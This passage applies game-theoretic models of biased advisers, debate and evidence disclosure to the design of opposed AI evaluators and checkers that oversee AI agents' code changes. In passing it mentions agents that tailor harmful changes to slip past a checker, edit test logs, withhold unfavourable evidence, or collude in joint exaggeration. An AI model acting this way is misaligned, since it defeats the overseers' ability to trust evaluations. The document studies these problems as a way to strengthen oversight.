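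The second adviser can increase the loss if the judge gives its reports any weight. In the best equilibrium that Krishna and Morgan find with both advisers in use, the loss is 0.0247, about three times the loss with the first adviser alone. The cut-offs fall to about 0.01, 0.13 and 0.34, so the top interval covers nearly two-thirds of the range. Krishna and Morgan compare this to Gresham's law, the idea that bad money drives out good.

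The damage depends on the advisers knowing about each other. If each believed it was the only one, the judge could combine their separate reports and reduce the loss to 0.0081, slightly less than with the first adviser alone. Once the first adviser knows about the second, it gains by overstating θ when θ is near 0.1, so combining the reports this way no longer works.

If the advisers report at the same time, the judge can get around this by announcing that it will act on the lower of the two reports. If one cautious adviser tells the truth, the other gains nothing by reporting more, because the judge will ignore the higher figure, and reporting less would only reduce the testing. The judge then learns θ exactly. But Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, points out that two such advisers could meet beforehand and agree to exaggerate by the same amount,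 and neither would want to back out. The arrangement also fails if each adviser has even a tiny chance of misreading the situation.

A company that has a second cautious reviewer sign off on the first one's report should therefore not expect the second to correct the first one's bias. The second reviewer may still catch a fault the first overlooked. Krishna and Morgan deliberately leave out that benefit so that any gain in their model comes from the advisers' incentives.

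### Two advisers who lean opposite ways

The first adviser is now permissive, with a bias of −1/9, and the second is cautious, with a bias *b* of 1/9. Krishna and Morgan construct an equilibrium that works roughly as follows. The first adviser names an amount of testing. The second either agrees or objects by naming an amount at least 2*b* (about 0.22) higher. The judge follows the second adviser if the second objects, and the first adviser otherwise.

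For a change that deserves 0.50, the permissive adviser would like 0.39 and the cautious one 0.61. These are some of the reports the first adviser might consider.

| First adviser's report | Second adviser's best reply | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Objects with 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | Objects with 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 (the truth) | Agrees | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | Agrees | 0.55 |

If the first adviser tells the truth, the second can accept 0.50 or raise the figure to 0.72. Both are 0.11 away from the 0.61 it wants, so it gains nothing by objecting. If the first adviser understates the figure at all, the second does better by objecting. After a report of 0.45, agreeing would leave it 0.16 from 0.61, while the smallest objection, 0.67, leaves it only 0.06 away. After a report of 0.30, the smallest objection is 0.52, so the second adviser can name 0.61 itself.

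In both cases the permissive adviser ends up with more testing than if it had reported honestly. Overstating θ draws no objection, but it also leads to more testing than the permissive adviser wants. The permissive adviser therefore does best by reporting the truth, even though it disagrees with the judge about what to do. The judge never sees an objection in this equilibrium, because the threat of one is enough to keep the permissive adviser honest.

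The threat fails near the top of the range. For a change that deserves 0.90, the smallest objection would be 1.12, but the judge will never order more than the full programme. When θ is above 1 − 2*b*, or 7/9, the judge therefore learns only that it is in this top interval, and chooses the midpoint, 8/9. θ falls in the interval with probability 2*b*, and the average squared error there is (2*b*)²/12, so the expected loss is 2*b*³/3, or about 0.0009.

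| Whom the judge hears | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.0833 |
| One adviser with a bias of 1/9 | 0.0332 |
| Advisers with biases of 1/40 and 1/9, both given weight | 0.0247 |
| One adviser with a bias of 1/40 | 0.0083 |
| Opposed advisers with biases of −1/9 and 1/9 | 0.0009 |

Either of the two opposed advisers would leave a loss of 0.0332 alone, but together they are about nine times better for the judge than one adviser with less than a quarter of their bias. The first adviser could lean much further towards permissiveness without changing the result, because only the second one's bias enters the formula. Any change that deserves less than 7/9 of the full testing programme gets the amount of testing it deserves, so the gain doesn't come from accepting more of one error to avoid the other.

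This equilibrium is fragile, though, because the second adviser is exactly indifferent about objecting to the truth, so a small honest mistake can set off an objection. If the change deserves 0.50 but the second adviser estimates 0.51, it will prefer to object, and the amount of testing jumps to 0.72. The judge also has to know *b*. If the second adviser's bias is really 1/6 and the judge still asks for a gap of only 0.22, the second adviser will object to truthful reports.

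Opposed advisers who report at the same time have a similar problem. Gilligan and Krehbiel studied such advisers in 1989, as committees that inform a legislature. According to Krishna and Morgan, when the committees' biases are equal, opposite and between 1/4 and 1/2, both committees babble in that model's equilibrium, whereas taking turns would still reveal every θ below 1 − 2*b*. Battaglini later showed that simultaneous reports can reveal everything if the absolute values of the two biases add up to at most half the range.

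But suppose the permissive adviser reports 0.50 and the cautious one 0.51. Either could be lying. To keep either from gaining by lying, the judge has to choose an amount that both would regret. With biases of 1/9, that amount is below 0.29 or above 0.72, so a disagreement of 0.01 has to move the judge's choice by more than 0.2. Battaglini regards such equilibria as implausible for this reason, and proves that none survives small errors if both biases are large enough. Two language models reading the same code will rarely agree to the second decimal place, so 0.0009 is better read as a limit on what opposition could achieve than as a forecast.

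### Extremists, speaking order and rebuttals

Krishna and Morgan call an adviser with a bias of 1/2 or more an extremist. However much testing the change deserves, a cautious extremist would rather have the full programme than the right amount. If both advisers are extremists with opposite leanings, the judge learns nothing from them. Krishna and Morgan call this the crossfire effect, after an American television show that set an avowed right-winger against an avowed left-winger.

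One extremist can still be useful if it speaks first. In Krishna and Morgan's example, a permissive adviser with a bias of −1/2 speaks before a cautious one with a bias of 1/3. Neither could convey anything alone, because both biases exceed 1/4 in size. Together they reveal every θ below 1/3, and the loss falls from 0.0833 to about 0.0247. If they swap places, the judge learns nothing, because the second speaker's objection has to be at least twice its bias away from the first speaker's report. For an extremist, that distance is at least the whole range, so it cannot threaten to object.

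This matters for AI evaluators because designers usually reward an opposed pair only for the verdict. An advocate that scores a point whenever the judge approves a change gains from approval whether or not the change is sound, which makes it an extremist. If the advocate and its opponent can offer only cheap talk, each has the same reasons to make any given statement whatever the facts are. They therefore play the same game over every change, and the chance of approval can't depend on whether the change is harmful. The debaters that Irving and colleagues describe have rewards of this kind, so they can inform a judge only if the judge can check at least part of what they say, as with the traveller's passport.

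Milder advisers may not need such checks if they have enough turns to speak. Krishna and Morgan's published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), allows a rebuttal and finds that an extended debate between opposed advisers can then lead to full revelation, in which the judge always learns θ. The gap in the two-turn version was at the top of the range, where the cautious adviser had no room to object upwards. A rebuttal lets the permissive adviser object downwards from there, where there is plenty of room.

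With biases of −1/9 and 1/9, one arrangement that works is to split the range at 0.5.

- If the change deserves 0.5 or less, the permissive adviser names the amount and the cautious one may object upwards by at least 0.22, as before.
- If the change deserves more, the permissive adviser says so and the cautious one names the amount. The permissive adviser may then object downwards by at least 0.22 in its rebuttal.

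Every amount up to 0.5 has at least 0.22 of the range above it, and every amount over 0.5 has at least 0.22 below it, so the threat is always available. If the permissive adviser falsely claims that a change deserves more than 0.5, hoping to object later, the cautious adviser can still name the true amount. If the true amount is below 0.22, the cautious adviser can name 0.22, which the judge accepts as final. Either way, the permissive adviser does no better than if it had been honest. Each adviser now keeps the other honest in the part of the range where it has room to object.

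Extra turns can help a single adviser too. In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) let one adviser and the judge exchange messages over many rounds before the judge decides. This makes better outcomes possible for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35, and longer conversations produce better outcomes than shorter ones. The range includes biases above 1/4, where a single message from the adviser would convey nothing. An experiment that compares a debate with rebuttals to one adviser speaking once would therefore mix the effect of an opponent with that of a longer conversation.

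### More than one question at a time

Most decisions involve more than one quantity, which can make biased advisers far more useful. Suppose the judge has to choose both how much to test a change and when to release it. One adviser wants extra testing but agrees with the judge about release dates, while another wants early releases but agrees with the judge about testing. In Battaglini's solution, the judge believes each adviser only on the question where their interests match. The first adviser's report then affects only the release date, where it wants the same outcome as the judge, so it has no reason to lie. The same holds for the second adviser on testing.

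The biases don't have to match the two questions exactly. The judge can redescribe the decision as two mixtures of testing and timing, chosen so that each adviser is neutral about one of them. This is possible whenever the two biases do not lie along the same line. Battaglini (2002) writes in the published version that full revelation is generically possible "even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large".

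This equilibrium is more robust than the equilibria with a single question. Each adviser reports a different coordinate, so their reports can't contradict each other, and the judge never needs an extreme response to punish disagreement. Battaglini also shows that, with quadratic losses, the advisers can't gain by colluding, because at least one of them would do better by changing its report in any joint lie. But the judge has to know the direction of each adviser's bias.

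It is less clear that real advisers behave this way. Battaglini opens with the 1977 US House debate over the Clean Air Act, in which supporters of stricter rules presented evidence on health and the environment, and their opponents talked about jobs in the car industry. Each side spoke mainly about the subject it cared about. This is close to the reverse of the simple version of the equilibrium, in which the House would have listened to the car makers on health and to the environmentalists on jobs.

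Battaglini's method excludes only one case, in which the evaluators' biases point in opposite directions along the same line. An opposed pair falls into this case if one evaluator favors approval exactly as strongly as the other favors rejection. To use the method, an overseer would have to pick evaluators whose biases concern different things, such as one that gives too much weight to speed and another that gives too much weight to security.

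*Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) identifies another limit. Battaglini's method assumes that every combination of reports is possible, but many real quantities have bounds. In the paper's example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst favours education and a right-wing analyst favours the military. Under Battaglini's method, the policymaker takes the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one, and gives the remainder to healthcare.

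Suppose the right shares are 30% for education and 50% for the military. The left-wing analyst truthfully reports 50% for the military, but the right-wing analyst reports 60% for education, so the total comes to 110%. The policymaker can tell that one of them is wrong, but not which. The policymaker must respond to such impossible pairs of reports with a budget that makes lying unattractive to both analysts, and there may be no such budget.

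Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation is still possible if the biases are small compared with the range of possible states. For large biases, it depends on the shape of that range. If one outcome is the worst for both advisers, the judge can threaten to choose it whenever their reports conflict, and both will tell the truth. Without such an outcome, full revelation becomes impossible once the biases are large enough. Two evaluators with exactly opposite preferences have no such outcome, because whatever is worst for one is best for the other.

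Small mistakes in the reports also make full revelation harder. Ambrus and Takahashi look for equilibria in which a slight mismatch between the reports changes the judge's decision only slightly. When there are two questions and the range of possible states is bounded with a smooth edge, no such equilibrium reveals everything, however small the biases are, unless they point in exactly the same direction. Under mild conditions, though, two advisers whose biases are not completely opposed can still convey some information, no matter how biased they are.

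### When a cautious checker approves

A single biased adviser's advice is more informative when it goes against the adviser's own leaning, an advantage that these comparisons of average loss don't show. For example, when the adviser with a bias of 1/9 says "high", as a cautious adviser would be expected to, the judge learns only that θ is in a range 0.72 wide. When it says "low", the range is 0.28 wide. The average squared error after "high" is nearly seven times as large as after "low".

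In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert uses this effect to argue for biased advisers. Advice is worth having only if it might change the decision. A judge who already leans towards one option will switch only if the case for the other is strong, and a neutral adviser's recommendation to switch may be too weak. The same recommendation carries more weight from an adviser known to favour the first option, so the judge can reasonably prefer an adviser who shares that leaning.

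The lenient and strict checker settings from the previous section, which catch 90% and 98% of harmful code changes, fit this argument well.

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm before the check | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of harm after a rejection | 15.4% | 4.7% |
| Chance of harm after an approval | 0.106% | 0.025% |

More than 95% of the changes the strict checker rejects are harmless, so a rejection is only weak evidence of harm. Its approval is strong evidence that a change is safe, because it lowers the chance of harm by a factor of about 40, compared with about nine for the lenient checker's approval.

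If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold for rejection is about 0.1%, and an overseer without a checker would reject everything. The lenient checker doesn't help this overseer, who should still reject the changes it approves because their chance of harm is slightly above the threshold. The strict checker's approvals bring the chance of harm well below the threshold, so the overseer can act on them.

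Krishna and Morgan's opposed pair relies on the same effect. When the cautious adviser agrees that a change needs only 0.50, it gives up the chance to ask for more, so the judge can trust the figure. The judge learns less from a single checker's approval, because nobody has named an exact amount for the checker to confirm.

A checker's approval deserves this trust only if its caution depends on the code. A checker that rejected 98% of changes at random would also approve very rarely, but a change it approved would still have a 1% chance of being harmful. An evaluator rewarded for every rejection would have no reason to approve anything, so its approval would most likely be a mistake. The figure of 0.025% also assumes that harmful changes get past the strict checker at the usual rate of 2%. An agent that knows how the checker works could tailor harmful changes to it and get far more of them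 approved.

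## Opposed advocates who offer evidence

Advocates whose reward depends only on the verdict need evidence as well as words to inform a judge. Economists call evidence verifiable if an advocate can withhold it but not forge it. For example, the proponent, who argues for merging a change, can leave out a failing test but cannot turn it into a pass.

### What a judge can infer from silence

Suppose a company has ten security tests, each stricter than the last, and a change that passes one test also passes all the easier ones. The proponent knows the strictest test the change passes, and can show the judge that result or any easier one. If the proponent shows a pass on test 4, a trusting judge may guess that the strictest test the change passes is between 4 and 10, perhaps 7. A sceptical judge assumes the change fails test 5, because a proponent with a pass on test 5 would have shown it.

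This kind of scepticism lets the judge learn a change's exact level from a single advocate who always wants approval. If the change passes all ten tests, the proponent shows test 10. The judge can then infer from anything less that the change fails test 10, so a proponent whose change passes test 9 but not test 10 does best to show test 9, and so on down the list. Milgrom and Roberts therefore find that competition may be unnecessary when the judge is sophisticated and well informed.

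Being well informed is a demanding condition, because the judge has to know that the proponent wants approval, that the proponent has the test results, and that test 5 exists. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, uses a seller from Milgrom and Roberts's model to illustrate the problem. The seller can prove that a product meets one standard and not mention a stricter standard that it fails. A buyer who has never heard of the stricter standard has no reason to be suspicious.

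An opponent who argues against merging can make up for what the judge lacks. If a trusting judge guesses level 7 when the true level is 4, the opponent gains by showing the failure on test 5. If the judge guesses 3, the proponent gains by showing the pass on test 4. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) states that the judge learns everything if, whatever the facts are, some party wants them known. A second reviewer who also wants approval would not help, since both would leave out test 5.

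It is less clear whether opposition can correct a judge who starts out prejudiced. Botelho recounts a 1996 model by Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi in which a biased jury estimates how often a coin lands heads. The plaintiff pays for flips and reports only heads, the defendant reports only tails, and the jury naively treats the reports as a random sample. The jury still reaches the right answer in their numerical examples, because when the coin favours heads, heads are cheaper for the plaintiff to find than tails are for the defendant. But Farmer and Pecorino showed in 2000 that this result depends on the form of the bias. If the jury's bias multiplies the weight of one side's evidence, the bias persists and can even get worse.

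### Who should lose when nobody proves anything

The argument from silence also fails when the judge doesn't know how much the advocates know. Shin (1994) analyses this case in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*. A proponent who presents no evidence may be hiding a failed test or may never have run one, so the judge needs to assign a burden of proof. In Shin's later comparison of court procedures, opposed advocates have an advantage even over an arbitrator who investigates alone and is on average as well informed as they are, because the judge can place the burden on the correct side.

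In a simplified example, 10 of the 1,000 code changes are harmful, and for every change there is a conclusive proof that it is harmful or that it is harmless. The proponent finds the proof for 90% of changes and the opponent, searching independently, for 50%. A single investigator finds it for 70%, the average of the two. A miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, so the judge should reject any change with more than a 1% chance of harm.

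The investigator finds nothing for 3 of the harmful changes and 297 of the harmless ones. The chance of harm in this group is still 1%, so the judge learns nothing from the failed search. Approving the whole group is as bad as rejecting it, which produces 297 false alarms.

The judge learns more from the advocates' silence. The proponent shows only proofs of harmlessness and the opponent only proofs of harm, so neither offers a proof for the 5 harmful changes where the opponent's search failed or the 99 harmless ones where the proponent's did. The chance of harm in this group is 5 in 104, or about 4.8%. It is that high because a proponent that succeeds nine times out of ten would probably have proved a harmless change harmless, and the judge should therefore reject changes in this group.

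| Who looks for proof | Verdict when nobody shows any | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One investigator (70%) | Approve | 3 | 0 | 297 |
| One investigator (70%) | Reject | 0 | 297 | 297 |
| Proponent (90%) and opponent (50%) | Approve | 5 | 0 | 495 |
| Proponent (90%) and opponent (50%) | Reject | 0 | 99 | 99 |

When the better-informed proponent bears the burden of proof, the advocates produce a third as much loss as the investigator. When the opponent bears it, they produce considerably more, so the value of opposition depends on where the burden falls. An AI agent that wrote a change will often know more about it than any critic does, which is a reason to place the burden on the agent's side. A single cautious checker also rejects when in doubt, because misses are serious. The judge here has the further reason that the proponent could usually have removed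 the doubt.

Shin traces the advantage to increasing returns from an advocate's knowledge. Suppose the opponent finds proof half the time. Raising the proponent's success rate from 30% to 50% has no benefit, because the judge can do just as well by relying on the opponent. Raising it from 50% to 70% avoids the equivalent of 198 false alarms. For the investigator, every 20-point increase in the success rate avoids the equivalent of 198 false alarms. It therefore helps to have one very well-informed advocate. In this example, two advocates who each succeed 70% of the time would do no better than the investigator.

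The better-informed advocate also has to be the one whose knowledge can affect the decision. If a miss were only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the judge would want to approve when nobody proved anything, and the proponent's knowledge would no longer matter. The loss would then be 30 with the investigator and 50 with the advocates. The judge also has to know which advocate is better informed, which may be hard to tell with two language models.

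Shin's comparison is also limited because, as Gentzkow and Kamenica point out, the advocates get two independent draws of the evidence and the investigator gets only one. In the code example, an investigator with both advocates' sources would find nothing for only 5% of changes and would cost 49.5, half as much as the advocates. Part of the apparent advantage of opposition therefore comes from searching twice.

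*Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2015) removes this difference by comparing experts hired by the two sides of a lawsuit with the same number hired by the court. Suppose the judge initially gives the defendant a 60% chance of being in the right. Each expert has a 50% chance of finding evidence, and that evidence points to the right side 80% of the time. Kim's formulas then give these rates of wrong verdicts.

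| Experts consulted | Hired by the parties | Hired by the court |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| One | 30% | 30% |
| Two | 29.2% | 24.2% |

When the only expert is hired by the plaintiff, concealment does no harm. The plaintiff hides a finding that favours the defendant, but the judge rules for the defendant anyway when the plaintiff presents no evidence. When each side has an expert, concealment can change the ruling. If the defendant's expert finds evidence for the plaintiff and the plaintiff's expert finds nothing, the defendant stays silent and wins. A second partisan expert therefore adds very little here, while a second neutral expert cuts errors by nearly six percentage points.

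### Splitting the difference between extremes

Sometimes the judge has to estimate a quantity, such as how much a change slows down a program. Suppose there are ten measurements. The proponent shows the smallest, the opponent the largest, and the judge takes the midpoint. A neutral investigator would report the average of all ten. Kobayashi and Froeb compared these two kinds of estimator, one based on each party's most favourable evidence and the other on the sample mean, and concluded that neither regime dominates.

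Which is better depends largely on the shape of the data. If the ten measurements are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the variance is about 0.0038 for the midpoint of the extremes and about 0.0083 for the average. Here the judge does better with two slanted measurements than with an honest summary of all ten, because the extremes mark the ends of the range and the true mean lies halfway between them.

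Heavier tails reverse this ranking. For ten draws from a bell curve, the variance of the midpoint is about 0.186 times that of a single measurement, compared with 0.1 for the average. One freak measurement that is too high by 1 second raises the midpoint by half a second but the average by only a tenth. Software failures often have heavy tails, where most runs go fine and a few are disastrous, so the midpoint may be a poor estimate there.

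The midpoint's accuracy also depends on both sides searching equally hard. If the opponent takes 20 measurements from the same 0-to-1 range and the proponent takes 5, the opponent's largest will average about 0.95 and the proponent's smallest about 0.17. The midpoint is then about 0.56 instead of 0.5. A judge who knows how many measurements each side took can correct for this, but an advocate that reports one measurement out of 20 has no reason to disclose that it left out the other 19.

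The two sides can disagree about what the evidence means even when all of it has been disclosed. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that hears each side's explanation of the same evidence and picks the more likely one. If the court always judges correctly which is more likely, both sides have to propose the best explanation available, because an exaggerated explanation would lose to a slightly less exaggerated one.

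A court that makes mistakes gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. Froeb and colleagues let the plaintiff's chance of winning be

*L*ₚ^λ / (*L*ₚ^λ + *L*_d^λ),

where *L*ₚ and *L*_d are the likelihoods of the plaintiff's and the defendant's explanations, and λ measures how well the court can tell them apart. Suppose the plaintiff's explanation is half as likely as the defendant's. The plaintiff wins half the time if λ is 0, a third of the time if λ is 1, and about 3% of the time if λ is 5. At low values of λ, a far-fetched explanation with a large payoff can be worth the risk. When the two sides face different trade-offs between credibility and payoff, their exaggerations don't cancel, and the average decision favours whichever side has the more extreme and less likely explanation. The bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing explanations or as evidence accumulates. An overseer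 usually turns to opposed AI evaluators because it cannot judge the work well itself, which is the situation in which this bias is largest.

### Paying for the search

The discussion so far has assumed that advocates look for evidence without any incentive. In practice, someone has to decide whether another hour of testing is worthwhile, and the best-known case for opposed advocates, made by economists, addresses this problem. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask how to motivate people to look for evidence on both sides of a question when their pay can depend only on the final decision.

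*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out a version of the model that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a company can expand a new feature, withdraw it or leave it as it is. Expanding the feature is justified if only evidence of benefit turns up, and withdrawing it is justified if only evidence of harm does. If both kinds turn up, or neither does, the company leaves the feature as it is. Searching for either kind of evidence costs *K* and succeeds 40% of the time.

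It is expensive to motivate a single investigator to look for evidence of both benefit and harm, because the two cancel out. If the investigator finds both, the company leaves the feature alone, just as it would if the investigator found neither. A bonus for leaving the feature alone would reward doing no work, so suppose the company pays the bonus only when it expands or withdraws the feature. An investigator who looks for one kind of evidence earns the bonus 40% of the time. Looking for both raises this only to 48%, since exactly one of the searches has to succeed. If each search costs *K*, the bonus has to be at least 12.5*K* to make the second search worthwhile. At that minimum, the company expects to pay 6*K* for work that costs 2*K*. If each search succeeded half the time or more, the second search would not raise the chance of a bonus at all, and no bonus would be large enough.

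Using two advocates avoids the problem. One looks for benefits and earns a bonus only if the company expands the feature, while the other looks for harms and earns a bonus only if the company withdraws it. Each earns its bonus when its own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about 4.2*K* is enough to make each search worthwhile, and the company expects to pay 2*K* in total.

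The single investigator has an even worse incentive if it can hide what it finds. It would then earn the bonus whenever at least one search succeeded, because it could hide one side of any conflicting evidence. In this example the searches produce conflicting evidence 16% of the time, and in all those cases the company would change a feature it should have left alone. An advocate can also hide evidence against its own cause, but it has much less to hide, because its job is to search only for evidence in favor.

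Kim notes that Dewatripont and Tirole's single investigator favours neither cause but isn't impartial either, because it gains from any departure from the status quo. The model therefore compares two ways of rewarding self-interested agents. It doesn't show how two advocates would compare with an investigator who only wants the right decision.

Kim's own lawsuit model gives part of the answer. With the numbers used above, an expert produces evidence for the plaintiff in 22% of cases, correctly in 16% and wrongly in 6%. The plaintiff gains from all of it, so hiring the expert is worth up to 0.22 of the value of winning. An impartial court has to subtract the errors, so to the court the expert is worth only 0.10 of the value of a correct verdict. If the expert's cost lies between these figures, only the plaintiff will hire one. Errors then fall from 40% to 30%, whereas a neutral court would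 have hired no expert and left them at 40%. When experts are cheap enough for the court to hire them too, the court's experts do at least as well.

According to Kim, later models by Giuliana Palumbo and others also support the claim that competition makes information cheaper to obtain. *Partisan Advocates* extends this claim to contracts that reward the information as well as the decision, and still finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

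Gordon Tullock objected that opposed parties duplicate each other's work and spend money producing misleading evidence. By contrast, Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure is always cheaper for a given level of accuracy. But spending under that procedure depends mainly on what the parties can afford, so accuracy may be too low and unequal between cases. An overseer who runs both AI evaluators can remove much of that inequality by giving them equal computing budgets, but still has to decide how large the budgets should be.

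### Searching in turn

Beniers and colleagues find another drawback of using opposed advocates when the search takes time. Suppose the advocate for expanding the feature finds evidence in the first week. The advocate for withdrawing it can now at best restore the status quo, so a bonus paid only for withdrawal gives that advocate no reason to keep searching. The company therefore has to pay something for the status quo as well. But an advocate can then earn money by doing nothing, so the company also has to raise the bonus for an outright win.

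The extra pay can be large. Suppose each kind of evidence exists half the time, and a week's search finds existing evidence half the time. An advocate's chance of success is 25% in the first week. After a failed week the evidence is less likely to exist, so the chance falls to one in six. To keep both advocates searching, the company has to pay 12*K* in total, split equally if the status quo stands and all to the winner if one side wins. Each advocate expects 6*K* for searches that cost it 1.75*K* on average, so 4.25*K* is surplus, which economists call rent.

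Most of the rent disappears if the advocates take turns. When the second advocate starts, the company already knows what the first found, so it can offer a bonus for whichever decision a successful search would now lead to. With two weeks each, the rent falls to 0.5*K* per advocate, but the search takes four weeks instead of two. If the company has only two weeks, each advocate gets one, and the rent falls to zero, but they find less evidence. Beniers and colleagues compare this to government budgets, where ministries first make the case for spending and the finance ministry then looks for cuts.

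### Attacking the other side's evidence

An opponent can also try to discredit the proponent's evidence without producing any of its own. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) study this in a model close to Shin's. The evidence may be a single suggestive piece, or it may also include a conclusive one. A plaintiff who shows only the suggestive piece may be hiding the conclusive one. The defendant's lawyer can then ask questions that give a noisy indication of whether the plaintiff is hiding something.

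Cross-examination on its own makes verdicts worse in this model. The lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail as often as possible, so he or she chooses questions that discredit the plaintiff just enough for the plaintiff to lose. After a failure, the judge thinks both sides are equally likely to be right, so ruling for the defendant is no more accurate than ruling for the plaintiff. For any given evidence, cross-examination therefore turns some errors in the plaintiff's favour into errors in the defendant's favour without changing the total.

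The total rises because both sides search less. The plaintiff is less likely to win with the evidence it finds, and the defendant can rely on questions instead of counter-evidence. In one of Fluet and Lanzi's numerical examples, the plaintiff's chance of finding the evidence falls from 86% to 79% and the defendant's from 50% to 31%. The questions expose 85% of plaintiffs who are hiding something but also discredit 44% of those who are not.

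Re-examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer asks further questions, reduces errors on the same evidence below the level without any cross-examination. It helps some dishonest plaintiffs, but it helps enough honest ones to outweigh that. The plaintiff still has less reason to search for evidence than if nobody could question it, so the net effect depends on whether the reduction in errors outweighs the weaker incentive to search. For AI evaluators, this supports letting a proponent answer its critic, especially when the critic can win by raising doubts that the judge cannot check.

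The models' results also change if an advocate can fake evidence at a cost. Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, find that at most one party then testifies. A party testifies if the evidence strongly favours it, and neither does if the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected. An AI agent that can edit test logs is such an advocate unless the judge reruns the tests.

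### When more persuaders reveal more

Competition can also reduce what the judge learns. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies, each of which can stay silent or reveal how well its drug works for each patient. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient, independently of the other drug. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy it only if they think it is more likely than not to work well. The table shows the share of patients who buy from company 1 and company 2, in that order.

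| | Company 2 silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, because if it reveals, most patients learn that its drug won't work well for them and many of them go to the rival. Both therefore stay silent, and each sells to 25% of patients. If they colluded to reveal, each would sell to 34%, and patients would be better informed than they are under competition.

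The result changes if each company can also test its rival's drug. Each would then gain by exposing the other, and full revelation becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition never reveals less than collusion, whatever the parties want, if and only if each party can on its own add any information that all of them could produce together. The theorem covers equilibria in which nobody randomises. It rules out only a less informative outcome, so competition may still reveal facts other than those that matter most to the judge. If the parties also have access to the same tests, adding another party or making their interests more opposed cannot make the least informative equilibrium less informative.

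An overseer can check this condition in practice. Two AI evaluators come close to meeting it if both can run any test on the same code. Agents that each report only on their own code fail it and may both keep quiet, like the drug companies. The theorem also assumes that tests are free, that their results are public and that both parties choose them at the same time. When parties take turns, one may withhold a favorable fact because it expects the other to respond with something more damaging. The model also doesn't cover a party that can bury a useful result under thousands of irrelevant ones.

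The drug companies have partly shared interests, since together they sell more when both reveal. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study the case where whatever one persuader gains, the other loses. They find that for most such preferences, every equilibrium reveals all the facts.

In the case of the code changes, suppose the judge rejects any change with more than a 1% chance of harm. If the chance is 0.5%, the judge will approve the change, and the opponent will lose unless new evidence appears. A conclusive test would give the opponent a 0.5% chance of winning instead of none. If the chance of harm is 4.8%, the proponent is losing, and the same test would give the proponent a 95.2% chance of winning. As long as the facts are uncertain, one side is losing and wants a conclusive test, and the other side can't prevent it.

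This depends on each advocate being rewarded for the verdict. Suppose instead that the proponent's reward were proportional to the judge's final probability that the change is harmless, and the opponent's to the probability that it is harmful. A test could raise or lower those probabilities, but a judge who reasons correctly expects no change on average. Neither advocate would therefore gain on average from running the test, and neither would run it if it cost even a little.

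## Setting incentives for AI evaluators with unknown biases

In the last two sections, the judge usually knew which way each evaluator leaned. An overseer of AI systems often doesn't, because a model's preferences emerge from training and nobody can reliably identify them. But the overseer can easily set the evaluators' rewards, which courts and legislatures can seldom do so freely. Bergemann and colleagues study how to set these rewards for an opposed pair and for a single monitor.

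Suppose AI agents set the temperature in the halls of a data centre. The right temperature on a given day, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 21 °C. The agents know θ but the overseer doesn't. The overseer's loss is the squared error, as before. An agent with a bias of 0.3 prefers a hall 0.3 degrees warmer than θ, perhaps because that saves electricity.

### Two agents with coupled rewards

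Two agents each control the temperature in one hall, and the same temperature is right for both halls. The first agent has a bias of 0.3 and the second has a bias of −0.1. Left alone, each misses the right temperature by the amount of its bias, so the total loss is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.1.

Penalising both agents equally whenever the halls differ brings the halls closer together, but not to the right temperature. The penalty lowers the first agent's setting as much as it raises the second's, so the average error stays at 0.1 degrees. Even a harsh penalty leaves both halls about 0.1 degrees too warm. Equal penalties work only if the two biases are equal and opposite.

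Under Bergemann and colleagues' coupled rewards, each agent's reward also depends on the difference between the halls, but the overseer sets the rewards using what it knows about how the biases are related. Suppose the overseer knows that the second agent's bias is always a third the size of the first's and in the opposite direction, but not how large either is. The first agent should then receive a heavier penalty than the second. In the table, *D* is the difference between the two halls.

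| Penalties | Error in first hall | Error in second hall | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.30 | −0.10 | 0.1000 |
| 4.5*D*² for each agent | +0.12 | +0.08 | 0.0208 |
| 7*D*² for the first, 2*D*² for the second | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.0008 |

The general version requires the biases to lie on a known downward-sloping curve, *b*₂ = *f*(*b*₁), that passes through zero. Because *b*₂ falls as *b*₁ rises, each value of the gap *b*₂ − *b*₁ occurs at only one point on the curve. The rewards make the agents disagree by η(*b*₂ − *b*₁), where the overseer chooses η. In the last row of the table, η is 0.1 and the halls differ by 0.04 degrees, so the biases must be 0.4 apart, which on this curve makes them 0.3 and −0.1.

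The reward formulas map each possible disagreement to the right correction for each agent, so the overseer never has to ask the agents about their biases. The remaining loss is η²(*b*₂ − *b*₁)²/2, which the overseer can make as small as it likes by reducing η. Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the loss a hundred times smaller.

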